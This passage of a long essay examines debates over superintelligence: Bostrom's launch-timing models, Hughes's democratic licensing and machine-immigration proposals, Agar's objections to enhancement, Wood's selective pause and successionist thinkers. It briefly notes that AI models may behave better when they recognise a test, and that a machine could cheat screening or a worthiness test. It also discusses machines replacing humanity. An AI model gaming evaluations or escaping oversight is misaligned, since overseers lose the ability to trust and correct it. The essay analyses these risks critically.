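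Häggström's main objection is about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much, but he wants at least a solid majority of humanity to agree before anyone takes such a risk. He doubts that they would. He expects that an ordinary person would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and would wonder about the sanity of anyone who offered it. He does not accept the argument that people misunderstand their own interests as a reason to gamble with their lives.

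Bostrom replied on LessWrong that a patient also needs to know the odds, and that one can work them out without settling who should decide. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he wants to know which way people should push. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not meet the demand for consent, which the paper never discusses. Averaging also obscures the problem, because in the worked example a launch after 9.4 years is best for the average person but more than three years too early for someone who expects to live another sixty, and that person has no way to opt out.

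Bostrom's defenders on the forum went further than he did in arguing that people would die because of delay. One wrote that a government that blocks a cure harms the people who die without it, just as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient. Others replied that most people would blame the disease, and that failing to save someone differs from killing them. Both sides have a point. A regulator who delays a known cure bears some responsibility for the deaths, but superintelligence is not a known cure, and a regulator who delays it also protects people from a developer who might kill them. If the distinction between killing and failing to save matters at all, it favours delay, because a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades.

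### Would people really live that long?

The calculation also depends on how much a successful launch would extend life. Raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a million shortens the wait in the worked example only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Several readers thought the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one wrongly suspected that a larger number would have made an immediate launch best almost everywhere. A disappointing result would matter far more. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best wait would be about 19.5 years and the risk at launch about 6 per cent.

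Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing that didn't require superintelligence would change his answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the machine would be much safer. Readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in detail. He answered that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible. That reply gives some support to Yudkowsky's suggestion to allow AI for biology under a ban, because such AI could make waiting less harmful.

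Readers also mentioned cryonics, which the paper leaves out. If doctors could preserve the dying well enough for a later superintelligence to revive them, far fewer people would die permanently because of a delay. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current preservation methods work, but notes that almost nobody uses them.

His models have only two outcomes, long life for everyone or death for everyone. A machine that obeyed a few powerful people might leave the rest alive in permanent servitude, and one reader thought many near-misses at alignment would typically end in similar ways. Others doubted that everyone would get the new medicine. If only half of the survivors did, the average gain would fall by about half. This would hardly change the best date for the average person, but those who got nothing would have shared the risk of extinction without gaining any extra years.

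### The 97 per cent figure

The number people remember from the paper, 97 per cent, comes from its crudest model. When a reader on LessWrong wrote that Bostrom found a 97 per cent risk acceptable, Bostrom replied that this was highly misleading. The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and he built the later models because this one leaves so much out.

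Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The reader argued that killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years each would then score the same as a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it, because some people would be left to carry on. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected deaths are the same, and that such a lottery would leave its survivors and victims very unequal. Those are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they are also reasons to distrust a calculation that gives both options the same score.

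Another reader predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the advice to move fast, and forget the conditions attached to them. Bostrom agreed this was plausible and said he had no talent for staying "on message". Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He had felt a similar unease in 2016 about Bostrom's earlier claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. A politician who took that claim literally could sacrifice millions of living people for a tiny gain in safety. Policymakers could also take the 97 per cent figure literally and risk humanity's survival to benefit people alive today.

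## Transhumanists who want democratic control of AI

Bostrom worked out when to launch a superintelligence but did not settle who should decide. The sociologist James Hughes, who argues for a democratic transhumanism, wants elected governments to have the final say over dangerous technologies and to keep the most powerful machines under public control. Hughes's old opponent Nicholas Agar thought posthumans would come to dominate everyone else. In October 2026 Hughes wrote that Agar had been right about the danger but wrong about its source.

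### Rights for persons of any species

In his 2004 book, *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes tried to interest social democrats and Greens in transhumanism, a movement that libertarians had led. He proposed that adults be free to change their own bodies and brains, that regulators test enhancements for safety, and that public health care pay for them so that the poor could get them too. According to Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, a critical review by Ronald Bailey, Hughes would also let the United Nations tax companies and countries, keep a standing army and control the risks of new technologies worldwide. Hughes accepts that the rich may get an enhancement first, because he thinks their spending will probably make later versions better and cheaper for other people.

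Hughes bases rights on personhood instead of species. He defines a person as a self-aware being with desires and plans for the future, which covers chimpanzees and may one day cover some machines. He calls the belief that only humans can be citizens "human-racism". Greater intelligence doesn't make anybody more of a person, so the enhanced and the unenhanced would have the same rights. Hughes doubts that unmodified people will see posthumans as a separate group. He expects the political division to be between people who want wider access to the technology and people who side with the companies and governments denying it.

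### Licences for dangerous minds

Hughes (2007) applied these ideas to AI in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. He agreed with Yudkowsky that machines would probably surpass people and could be very dangerous, but he doubted that anyone could make them permanently friendly, because a machine might edit its own values. He also expected them to be very strange, and used his family's gecko as an illustration. He said that he shared 60 per cent of his DNA with it, and his family had fed it every day for ten years, but he had never felt that he was communicating with it.

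Hughes thought that any mind, human or machine, should need a licence to use abilities as dangerous as a car or a gun. Under his proposal, only accountable governments would control abilities as dangerous as a nuclear bomb, and they might have to ban some machines outright. Speaking to an audience that included many people eager for the Singularity, he said it might not always be "better to be dead than to delay" it.

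Governments would also have to watch for machines built without permission. Hughes feared that programs could evolve in computer networks, perhaps no smarter at first than cockroaches. A program called the Storm Worm had just spread to as many as two million computers and was attacking researchers who tried to examine it. He wanted governments and security firms to develop ways to detect and counter self-willed programs. As evidence that countries could cooperate, he cited the 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty countries agreed to restrict trade in supercomputers and some kinds of software. But the police might need a powerful AI of their own, and he wondered whether they could control it any better than a soldier controls an elephant in battle. He therefore wanted people to enhance their intelligence fast enough to keep up with AI.

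Hughes also proposed that a machine able to understand and obey the duties of a citizen should be able to own property and vote. But a company with enough chips could run ten million copies of one such program, and if each copy had a vote, they could decide most national elections. To prevent this, a democracy would have to limit the copies or count them all as one voter, and either rule would treat machine persons differently from human ones.

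Hibbard, who had called for a public agency to regulate AI, saw a more basic threat to democracy. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he argued that societies have moved towards equality among people of roughly equal intelligence, and that intelligent machines could reverse this. Agar feared that enhanced people would do the same.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

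In his 2010 book, *Humanity's End*, Agar rejects only radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond the present human range, and accepts moderate enhancement within or close to it. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, repeats Agar's examples of the upper end of that range: Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's 122-year lifespan.

Agar's central idea is species-relativism, which holds that an experience can be valuable to members of one species and worthless to members of another. People can therefore reasonably prefer a human life even if a posthuman one is better by some objective standard, just as parents prefer their own child to a cleverer one. He imagines a boy of ten who loves model aeroplanes and has a crush on a girl who loves them too. By forty, the boy has probably lost interest in both. Agar thinks adults who chose to increase their intelligence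 tenfold would likewise lose interest in their marriages, friendships and political causes.

The philosopher Mark Walker asked whether Agar should then recommend a pill that stopped children developing at ten. Agar said no, because children know that childhood is a stage on the way to something else, and adults don't see adulthood that way. But Max More called humanity itself a transitory stage, and for anyone who shares his view, enhancement is more like growing up than losing oneself. Blackford thinks people probably have to decide by their current values, but he points out that those values include some willingness to change. He still sees reason to go in small steps, because radically enhanced people might judge the results by quite different standards.

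Agar also objects separately to each of four transhumanists. Kurzweil expects people to upload their minds, which Agar considers a bet, because an uploaded person is dead if the philosopher John Searle was right that computers only manipulate symbols without understanding them. Aubrey de Grey wants medicine to repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up. Agar replies that people with centuries to lose would be afraid to take any risk, and de Grey himself has predicted that a cure for ageing would lead to a ban on driving.

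Bostrom used David Lewis's theory of value to suggest that people may already hold some posthuman values. Agar answered that the theory is about what a person would want when fully informed, and that the wishes of a different kind of being are irrelevant to it. Bostrom replied that people already want to stay healthy, and that anyone who fully achieved this would live for about a thousand years. This is a good argument about lifespan, but it is weaker for a tenfold increase in intelligence, which fewer people already want.

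Agar argues against Hughes that if posthumans were far more capable than everyone else, humans would keep their rights only as long as posthumans chose to respect them. Chimpanzees already meet Hughes's definition of a person, yet people destroy their habitats, keep them in zoos and experiment on them. Posthumans who thought of morality as a bargain would find that humans had less to offer every year. Posthumans who wanted the greatest total welfare might sacrifice some humans for it, and Agar suspects they would listen to human complaints much as researchers listen to a monkey's screeches. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, adds that the world's poor, who often can't get treatment even for malaria, would never have the choice of becoming posthuman.

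Agar sees two solutions, making everyone enhance themselves or banning radical enhancement, and he prefers the ban. He reverses More's rule by putting the burden of proof on enhancement's defenders. He answers the charge of human-racism by arguing that ordinary prejudice harms existing people, whereas preventing posthumans harms nobody because none exist yet. He would not deny the moral worth of any posthumans who did come into existence.

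### Agar's argument applied to machines

Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, says that almost every point in this case applies to superintelligence. He argues that people who live under a power they cannot understand are not free, even if it means them well, and that nobody has a duty to create beings that will replace or govern them. He therefore opposes those who would welcome machines as humanity's successors. He wants morality to centre on the kinds of consciousness that create value, because humans are the only creators of value anyone knows of. He doesn't think the universe favours humans, since he denies that there are objective moral facts. He would still extend moral concern to new kinds of mind, as long as they don't murder or subjugate the ones already included.

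Hughes argues that enhanced people differ from superintelligent machines because they arrive gradually. Spectacles, vaccines, cochlear implants and statins have changed what bodies can do, and none produced a new species with its own interests. He imagines a woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes, gets sick and grieves. People like her come one at a time, through medical systems that a democracy can regulate and pay for. He thinks superintelligent machines are arriving all at once and serve profit, and that even their makers don't understand them. Machine minds could also vary far more than the minds of mammals do, so he thinks an elephant with enhanced intelligence would be much more likely than a machine to fit into human society.

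Hughes calls his proposal a conservative immigration policy for machines. The democratic state would decide whether and how self-willed AI comes into existence. It would examine the values and behaviour of any machine with genuine interests and extend its legal status as the machine earned trust. A machine might eventually become a legal person, but no company could claim that status for its product from the start. Hughes supports very open immigration for people and admits the irony. He argues that human migrants have the same needs and fears as everyone else, whereas nobody knows what machine minds are.

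The examination would be difficult to conduct because some AI models already behave better when they recognise a test, and a machine that wanted citizenship would have strong reason to do the same. A long probation would help only if the machine had real chances to misbehave and couldn't tell when anyone was watching.

Hughes's comparison with immigration is also misleading, because a migrant exists before applying, while a machine mind exists only if somebody builds it. Agar's point about prejudice supports Hughes's position better. Refusing to build a self-willed machine wrongs nobody, but denying rights to one that can already suffer may wrong it badly. The state would therefore have to decide whether to allow such a machine before anyone trained it.

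A machine can be dangerous without having any interests. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a chapter of his 2022 book *The Singularity Principles*, David Wood points out that a cruise missile doesn't need to be conscious to kill people. An office that screened only machines with interests would miss such systems. The licences that Hughes proposed in 2007 would cover them, because they depend on what a machine can do, so his policy needs both the screening office and the licences.

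### How gradual is gradual?

Hughes's examples of enhancement are too easy, because Agar doesn't object to them. Spectacles and vaccines restore or protect ordinary abilities, as a prosthesis for dementia would. Agar objects only to abilities far beyond any human's. He could accept even those if the whole species acquired them over many generations, because parents and children would still be able to understand each other. The two men therefore disagree less about gradual change than Hughes suggests.

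They may disagree more about pace. Someone whose abilities grew by 10 per cent a year would be about 117 times as able after fifty years, although no single year would have brought a sharp change. Kurzweil expects much faster growth. At his pace, parents who refused the technology might become unable to follow their children's conversation before the children left school. Hughes's argument requires enhancement to be gradual, so he would need governments to slow it down, which is a mild form of what Agar asked for.

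Companies have released a long series of AI models, most somewhat more capable than the last, and governments could in principle extend trust to them in small steps too. But gradual improvement would not give a machine human family ties. The woman in Hughes's example is safe to live beside mainly because she shares other people's needs and attachments, and she might keep those even if her enhancement came overnight. His argument is stronger if it depends on that kinship instead of on speed. He is still right about speed in one respect, because a company can run millions of copies of a finished model at once.

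Kinship will not settle every case. Hughes mentions human brain tissue grown on silicon chips, and he expects many more mixtures of human, animal and machine. He calls the boundary between human and posthuman arbitrary and wants to look at the qualities a being needs for membership. Kurzweil forecasts that a person who merged with AI in the 2030s would soon do nearly all of their thinking with machinery. That person would have parents and the right to vote, but their mind would run mostly on the technology Hughes distrusts. If officials judged by values and behaviour alone, they would have to examine some of their fellow citizens.

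### Billionaires as posthumans

Hughes thinks Agar was most wrong about timing, because billionaires already have superhuman powers. He says their wealth gives them mass surveillance, political and legal power, and control of information, and that they already see their interests as separate from everyone else's. His main example is Elon Musk, who bought Twitter for $44 billion. Hughes complains that Musk was later free to cut federal agencies, including regulators of his own businesses, through the government cost-cutting effort called DOGE.

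The comparison between billionaires and posthumans is weak. Agar feared beings whose reasons nobody else could follow, but most people can understand why a billionaire would want fewer regulators. Billionaires also grow old, quarrel with one another and pay taxes when legislators require it. Their power matters more for Hughes's own policy. The people who build machine minds have enough money to influence the governments that would screen those minds, and a superintelligence that obeyed its owner would add to the owner's power even if it had no goals of its own. An immigration policy for machines would do little to restrain such an owner.

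### Restricting some AI and speeding up the rest

David Wood, who argued with More in 2023 about how to regulate AI, calls himself a singularitarian on his business card. Unlike Yudkowsky, he uses the word for someone who believes that AGI is possible, perhaps within a few decades, that it would transform human life and be very hard to control, and that the outcome could be terrible or wonderful. Someone can believe all this without being in a hurry. In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, another chapter of his book, Wood explains why he wanted the world to adopt rules early. He thought AGI might well arrive after 2030 but couldn't rule out that it would come by then, and the slow response to climate change suggested that agreement would take a long time.

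Wood (2025), in *An audacious singularity analogy*, would steer development away from AI that has autonomy, a will of its own or workings that nobody can inspect, and towards systems without these features, such as the "Scientist AI" favoured by Yoshua Bengio and the "Tool AI" favoured by Anthony Aguirre. This would be a selective pause that applies only to the dangerous kind of AI. Wood has also sketched an international agreement along these lines. Governments would accept that nobody gains by winning a "suicide race" to superintelligence and that passive AI can provide the main benefits. They would monitor one another's compliance and stop countries outside the agreement from breaking its terms.

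Regulators deciding what to monitor could start from Wood's March 2023 list of the minimum conditions for a catastrophe caused by software. The software must be able to influence events, if only by pressuring people, and have access to something that could seriously harm them. It must also work in ways they may not understand, anticipate their countermeasures, and act too quickly or secretly for them to switch it off in time. The list doesn't include consciousness or a sudden leap in ability, so regulators could use it without settling the disputes about either. Wood is less hopeful than Hughes that enhancement will let humans keep up with AI. He doubts that human understanding can improve as fast as software, which isn't limited by the size of a skull, and he notes that some of the world's most dangerous people are already very intelligent.

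Wood wants to offer people a cure for ageing along with restrictions on AI. He expects those who hear only "pause" or "sacrifice" to rebel, and to complain that any attempt to steer AI will leave people to die of old age. If safer AI could deliver rejuvenation quickly, they would have less reason to resist. He compares this to energy, where pleading with people to burn less fuel achieved little, but they will switch happily once clean power is cheaper. He hopes developers will likewise move to safer AI without having to give anything up.

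One weakness in the comparison is that customers lose nothing by switching to wind power, while Wood's safer AI, like Karnofsky's tools, would have to compete with agents. A system without autonomy might find as many drugs as an agent and still lose most of the market. Its users could also connect it to a program that acts on its advice, restoring much of the autonomy its designers left out. Wood concedes that his analogy is too simple, that powerful interests will resist, and that the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw. If safer AI can't compete on price, governments will have to impose it, and his plan will then depend on the kind of democratic control that Hughes wants.

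### The libertarian reply

Ronald Bailey's main objection to Hughes is that a majority may forbid the technologies Hughes wants it to share. He accuses Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making" and argues that birth, death and the meaning of life are private matters, and that other citizens have no more right to vote on them than on a person's choice of lover. In his 2005 review he listed Germany, France, Sweden and Britain as social democracies that had outlawed genetic modification, cloning and stem cell research. The list was too sweeping, because Britain's fertility regulator had licensed a team in Newcastle to clone human embryos for stem cell research in 2004. But Germany did ban the creation of embryonic stem cell lines. Bailey also points out that elected representatives, not corporations, were behind the sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans.

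Transhumanists would be a tiny minority in most votes. Zoltan Istvan announced in October 2014 that he would run in the 2016 American presidential election for the Transhumanist Party. Five years later the party, by then led by Gennady Stolyarov II, claimed 880 members. Hughes has lost influence even within the movement. By his own account, libertarians and singularitarians came to dominate it after about 2009, with help from the investor Peter Thiel.

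In *The Case for Enhancing People*, Bailey (2011) dismisses fears of an "enhancement divide" as largely illusory and trusts existing institutions to keep the peace between enhanced and unenhanced people. In *Ronald Bailey Argues for Transhumanism at the Washington Post*, he wants individuals to make their own decisions about enhancing themselves with information technology as well as biotechnology. His critics in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Transhumanist libertarian* accuse him of hostility to democracy and of treating his libertarianism as if it were not an ideology, but grant that his general worry about majorities is valid.

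Bailey's argument covers choices about one's own brain, but not a decision to launch a superintelligence. Libertarians can still object that governments would regulate AI badly. More's warning that industries capture their regulators is especially awkward for Hughes, because he has complained about something very similar with Musk and the federal agencies. Hughes could answer that without an agency, the companies would decide alone.

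Slow regulation matters less for machine minds than for medicines. Patients die while officials decide whether to approve a treatment, but waiting does not harm a machine mind that nobody has built. People would lose only what it could have added to the AI they already had, which might include some cures. This holds only if the law forbids such machines until the government approves them. If the law allows them until the government objects, a slow government will act too late.

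Stopping control of AI from becoming control of enhancement is harder, because the two will overlap if people merge with machines. A government that can inspect AI systems could use the same power on brain implants, and a hostile majority might want it to. Legislators could limit this by requiring licences only for people and machines with abilities far beyond the present human range. They would need a threshold, and the obvious candidate is Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement. That would enforce a version of the limit Hughes has opposed for fifteen years.

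## Thinkers who would accept machines as humanity's successors

Successionists hold that machines will or should take over from humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that this can be good. Hughes, who wants democratic governments to decide whether machine minds may exist, rejects the idea that such minds should replace people. Successionism is rare, but several well-known AI researchers have held some version of it.

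Joy, Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed about almost everything to do with regulation, but all three thought the loss of humanity would be a disaster. A successionist may not see it that way. Suppose a future in which people survive is worth 1, a future in which machines replace them is worth s, and the probability of replacement is x. The expected loss from building the machines is then x(1 − s). If s is 0, a licence that lowers x by one percentage point saves 1 per cent of the future's value. If s is 0.9, the same licence saves only 0.1 per cent, and the delay may lose more. If s is above 1, the licence does harm, because it keeps humans in charge of a future that machines would use better. This calculation leaves out the deaths that a violent replacement would cause. Successionists disagree about how violent replacement would be and how people should prepare for it.

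### Moravec's mind children

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, predicted that machines would match human intelligence within forty years (by 2028). He thought that people inherit both their genes and everything they learn. Death is good for the genes, because each new generation tests a new combination of them, but it is "devastating for our other half", since much of what a mind has learned dies with it. Moravec also held that any mind hoping for immortality would have to keep adapting internally. If so, a person who lived for thousands of years would turn into something like a successor, and the difference between surviving and being replaced would be smaller than it seems.

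Moravec argues in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* that each step towards intelligent robots benefits the people who make and use them, much as Vinge had argued about automation. The robots would push people out of essential work and then, perhaps quickly, "displace us from existence". He is less alarmed by this than others are because he regards the robots as humanity's offspring, "ourselves in more potent form".

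Language models fit part of this description better than anything Moravec could have pointed to in 1988, because they learn from what people have written and so inherit the half of humanity that he wanted to save. But children also get their parents' needs and attachments by being born human, while a machine gets only what its training happens to give it. Parents also don't normally expect their children to drive them out of existence. Even the peaceful version of Moravec's future might not last. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to the Extropians' email list, Finney (1997) recalled Moravec's suggestion that machines living in space would leave the Earth alone for some time, which he called temporary stability.

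### De Garis and the war over artilects

Hugo de Garis, who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, thought people would fight over succession before it happened. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that twenty-first-century politics would centre on which species was to dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference on the subject. He published a book about the conflict he expected in 2005 and later summarised it in a short paper.

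In *The Artilect War*, de Garis expects humanity to split into three camps over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects far above the human level. Cosmists want to build artilects, because human concerns look petty in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and because building gods would satisfy a religious impulse that science has left them with. Terrans want to stop the Cosmists, because artilects might come to see people as pests. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves, which is roughly what Kurzweil hopes for, but de Garis expects the Terrans to treat Cyborgs as Cosmists.

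He estimates that a brain performs 10^16 bit operations a second and that an asteroid-sized artilect could perform 10^52, a trillion trillion trillion times as many. The second figure assumes that engineers can store one bit on a single atom, which he expected them to do by about 2020 but they have not done. The figure also measures speed rather than intelligence, and he admits that computers nearly as fast as a brain were still far from intelligent.

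The war begins because the Terrans know that they will lose once artilects exist. They plan to strike first, killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people, and the Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves. De Garis expects billions of deaths, based on extending the trend in death tolls from major wars. The Napoleonic Wars killed about 1 million people and the Second World War 50 to 100 million. If the toll grew by the same factor over another 130 years, a war around 2075 would kill between 2.5 and 10 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the trend is based on very few wars, and no war since 1945 has killed close to as many people as it would predict.

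The first strike makes sense only if the Terrans cannot tell how close the Cosmists are. Inspectors who could count chips and visit data centres would give the Terrans that information and a reason not to attack. De Garis leaves out inspections, licences and moratoria, so his two sides have few options besides building the machines and killing the builders. MIRI's draft treaty includes force against a country that builds a superintelligence, but as the last of several steps.

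De Garis is a half-hearted successionist. When he wrote the summary, he was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain, but he also feared that his grandchildren would die in the war. He used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and usually 40 to 60 per cent said yes.

### Sutton's case for preparing to hand over

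Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton allows that the successors could be augmented humans instead of machines. He wants people to think positively about the change and try to make it go well. Patel accepted all four steps but did not share Sutton's optimism.

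The first step in Sutton's argument matters most for regulation, but it proves less than he needs. Governments that disagree about how to run the world still agreed to give up chemical weapons, and a ban on superintelligence would likewise need agreement on only one thing. In the last step, Sutton claims only that power shifts "over time". Even if the shift is inevitable, people can still choose whether it happens in ten years or a thousand, and what kind of machine they hand over to.

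Sutton also places succession in the history of the universe, in which stars formed from dust and made planets, life arose on a planet, and living things are now producing designed minds. He calls people, animals and plants replicators, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. A designed mind is one that its makers understand and can therefore change at will. He thinks people should be proud of bringing about the transition from replicators to designed minds.

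By that definition, the leading AI models of 2026 are closer to replicators. Companies can copy a model in a moment, but engineers cannot read its goals from the numbers that make it up, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Anyone who shares Sutton's enthusiasm for design therefore has a reason to wait until somebody can design a mind.

Patel's objections were about what kind of successor people would get. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable giving power to a generation of Nazis just because they were family. He added that a Russian in the 1900s might have wanted change, but should have asked what kind before agreeing to the Bolshevik one. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or governments, and that he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad". He is right about most people's influence, but that is a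 complaint about how power works now and hardly a reason to give people less of it.

Near the end, Patel compared AI to a child whom parents raise to be honest without planning its career. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This concession is larger than it may have sounded, because people can't individually opt out of their species losing control of its planet the way they can decline a brain implant. If succession has to be voluntary, somebody must ask the public first and be able to stop the work if the public says no.

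### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", began on social media in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He drew on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how life might begin, which proposes that matter with a strong source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Accelerationists extend the idea to markets, technology and intelligence. They infer that the universe favours civilisations that capture ever more energy, and that people should help by building AI as fast as they can. The founders said they had no special loyalty to biology as the carrier of intelligence. Many people who have since adopted the label want only rapid growth and few rules, and don't see themselves as endorsing humanity's replacement.

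On this view, regulation is a futile attempt to resist physics. But if physics guaranteed the outcome, accelerationists would not need to campaign for it, and legislators are as much a product of the universe as engineers are. Dissipating energy also has little to do with what people value. A forest fire, for example, dissipates energy far faster than the forest did. Even if England's theory is right about how life began, it gives no reason to think that faster dissipation is better.

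The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a time described himself on Twitter with a word critics had coined for such views, argues that people who slow AI down are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. This is a harsher version of Kurzweil's argument about cures, and it does not depend on thermodynamics or on machines succeeding humanity. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* places such thinking in an "up wing" tradition that treats technology as a way out of political disputes. But someone still has to decide who bears the risk of a faster pace and who collects the profit.

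### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, wants machines to succeed humanity only if they deserve to. His "worthy successor" would be so much more capable and morally valuable than humanity that people should be glad to let it decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. A machine that killed everyone and then spent eternity on a pointless task would meet neither requirement.

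Faggella can therefore support regulation for the same reason that others reject it. If s in the earlier sum could be anything from zero to far above one, a successionist should care a lot about which machine gets built, and a race between companies is a poor way to choose. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he wants "the right amount" of AI regulation, which commits him to little. But the Lifeboat Foundation lists among his writings an essay on international AI governance, subtitled "We Unite or We Fight".

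Faggella's plan requires a test of whether a machine is worthy to succeed humanity, which a machine could cheat just as it could cheat Hughes's screening of machine citizens. Worthiness would also be harder to judge. Hughes's officials could observe for years whether a machine lived safely among people, while Faggella's would have to decide whether it was worth more than people. If they decided wrongly, there might be nobody left to challenge the decision.

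None of these five thinkers relies on the word "transhumanist" to make his case. Moravec was the closest to the movement, since Extropians were discussing his ideas by the 1990s. Verdon named his chip company Extropic. But transhumanists usually want to become posthuman themselves, whereas a successionist can be content if something else does instead.

### Musk's biological bootloader

In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer by loading its operating system. In *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis opens with Musk's message and then welcomes the role he feared. On 5 October 2026 Musk seemed to welcome it too, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological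 bootloader".

Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects some reactions to Elon Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also read it as a claim that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported more mildly that Musk had recast his old warning but was still concerned about safety.

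The sentence describes one way for humanity to succeed but leaves open what happens to humanity afterwards. A boot loader stays on the machine and runs again at every restart, so the metaphor doesn't require humans to be eliminated, though it does give them a humble role.

Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) is a Chinese translation of selected remarks by Musk from a podcast released on 20 October. He repeats that AI may threaten human survival. He says no individual can stop the race and he would rather take part than watch. He doesn't think people can keep control of machines that far outstrip them. He expects a superintelligence to observe humans from a distance without ruling them, as humans do with chimpanzees in a nature reserve. To bring this about, he would build curiosity and a love of truth into the machine, so that it finds human civilisation interesting enough to keep.

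So Musk accepts that humans will lose control but does not say that he wants them to disappear. His safeguard is still weak. Agar had already used chimpanzees to make the opposite point. Scientists experiment on them out of curiosity, and people maintain a reserve only as long as they think it is worth the land.

### Would the heirs be worth more?

Most versions of successionism rest on the argument that moral value lies in minds and in what they experience and achieve, whatever their species. On this view, machines could experience and achieve more than humans do, so a future full of machines could be better than one full of people.

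Many transhumanists, including Hughes, accept the first premise, that belonging to a particular species confers no special rights. That premise gives machines a claim to be treated as well as people are, but it doesn't permit machines or their builders to get rid of people, because belonging to a newer species confers no special rights either. Sutton warns people against feeling entitled to the future because they were here first. He has a point about the distant future, but a person's claim not to be killed doesn't depend on having arrived first.

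The second premise requires the machines to be conscious, since a universe of machines that felt nothing would contain no one for whom things could go well. Moravec saw "the beginnings of awareness" in the internal models that robots make of their surroundings, and predicted that this would grow into consciousness like a human's. But a robot needs a map of the room to avoid the furniture whether or not it experiences anything. Some philosophers think the right computations are enough for consciousness, while others, such as Searle, disagree, and nobody has a test that both sides would accept.

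A successionist can treat the question of whether the machines would be conscious as one more uncertainty. If the chance is 20 per cent, a future of conscious machines would have to be worth more than five times a human one for the gamble to be worthwhile. Successionists may say that it would be worth billions of times more, because machines could spread so much further. But if the future is that large, checking first would lose very little of it. On Bostrom's reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a century's delay in a future of a billion years loses one ten-millionth of its value. A century of research into consciousness would be worth the wait if it raised the chance of conscious successors by more than that. Humans who survived could still build conscious machines later, but unconscious machines that had replaced them might never do so. Someone who cared only about the total value of the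 future should therefore be in less of a hurry than Bostrom's heart patient.

Capability is a poor guide to value. Most people think a human life matters more than a mouse's, probably because people can love, plan and suffer in ways that mice can't. Successionists ask why the comparison should stop at humans, but a machine could outperform people at every task without loving, planning or suffering. A decent hospital also doesn't give cleverer patients priority. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that repeats one excellent experience forever. It would be immensely capable and might even be conscious, but few people would choose it as a successor.

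Moravec, Sutton and the accelerationists also argue that because life has produced ever more intelligent beings, people should not stand in the way of the next. This does not follow, because what has happened does not determine what people should want. Evolution also produced the malaria parasite, which people try to eradicate. Transhumanists are badly placed to use the argument, since they began by refusing to accept ageing and death merely because they were natural. More's complaint about "meekly accepting" natural limits applies equally to accepting extinction.

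### The TESCREAL critique

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, published a paper in the journal *First Monday* that treats successionism as part of a much larger group of ideologies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to why companies made AGI their goal.

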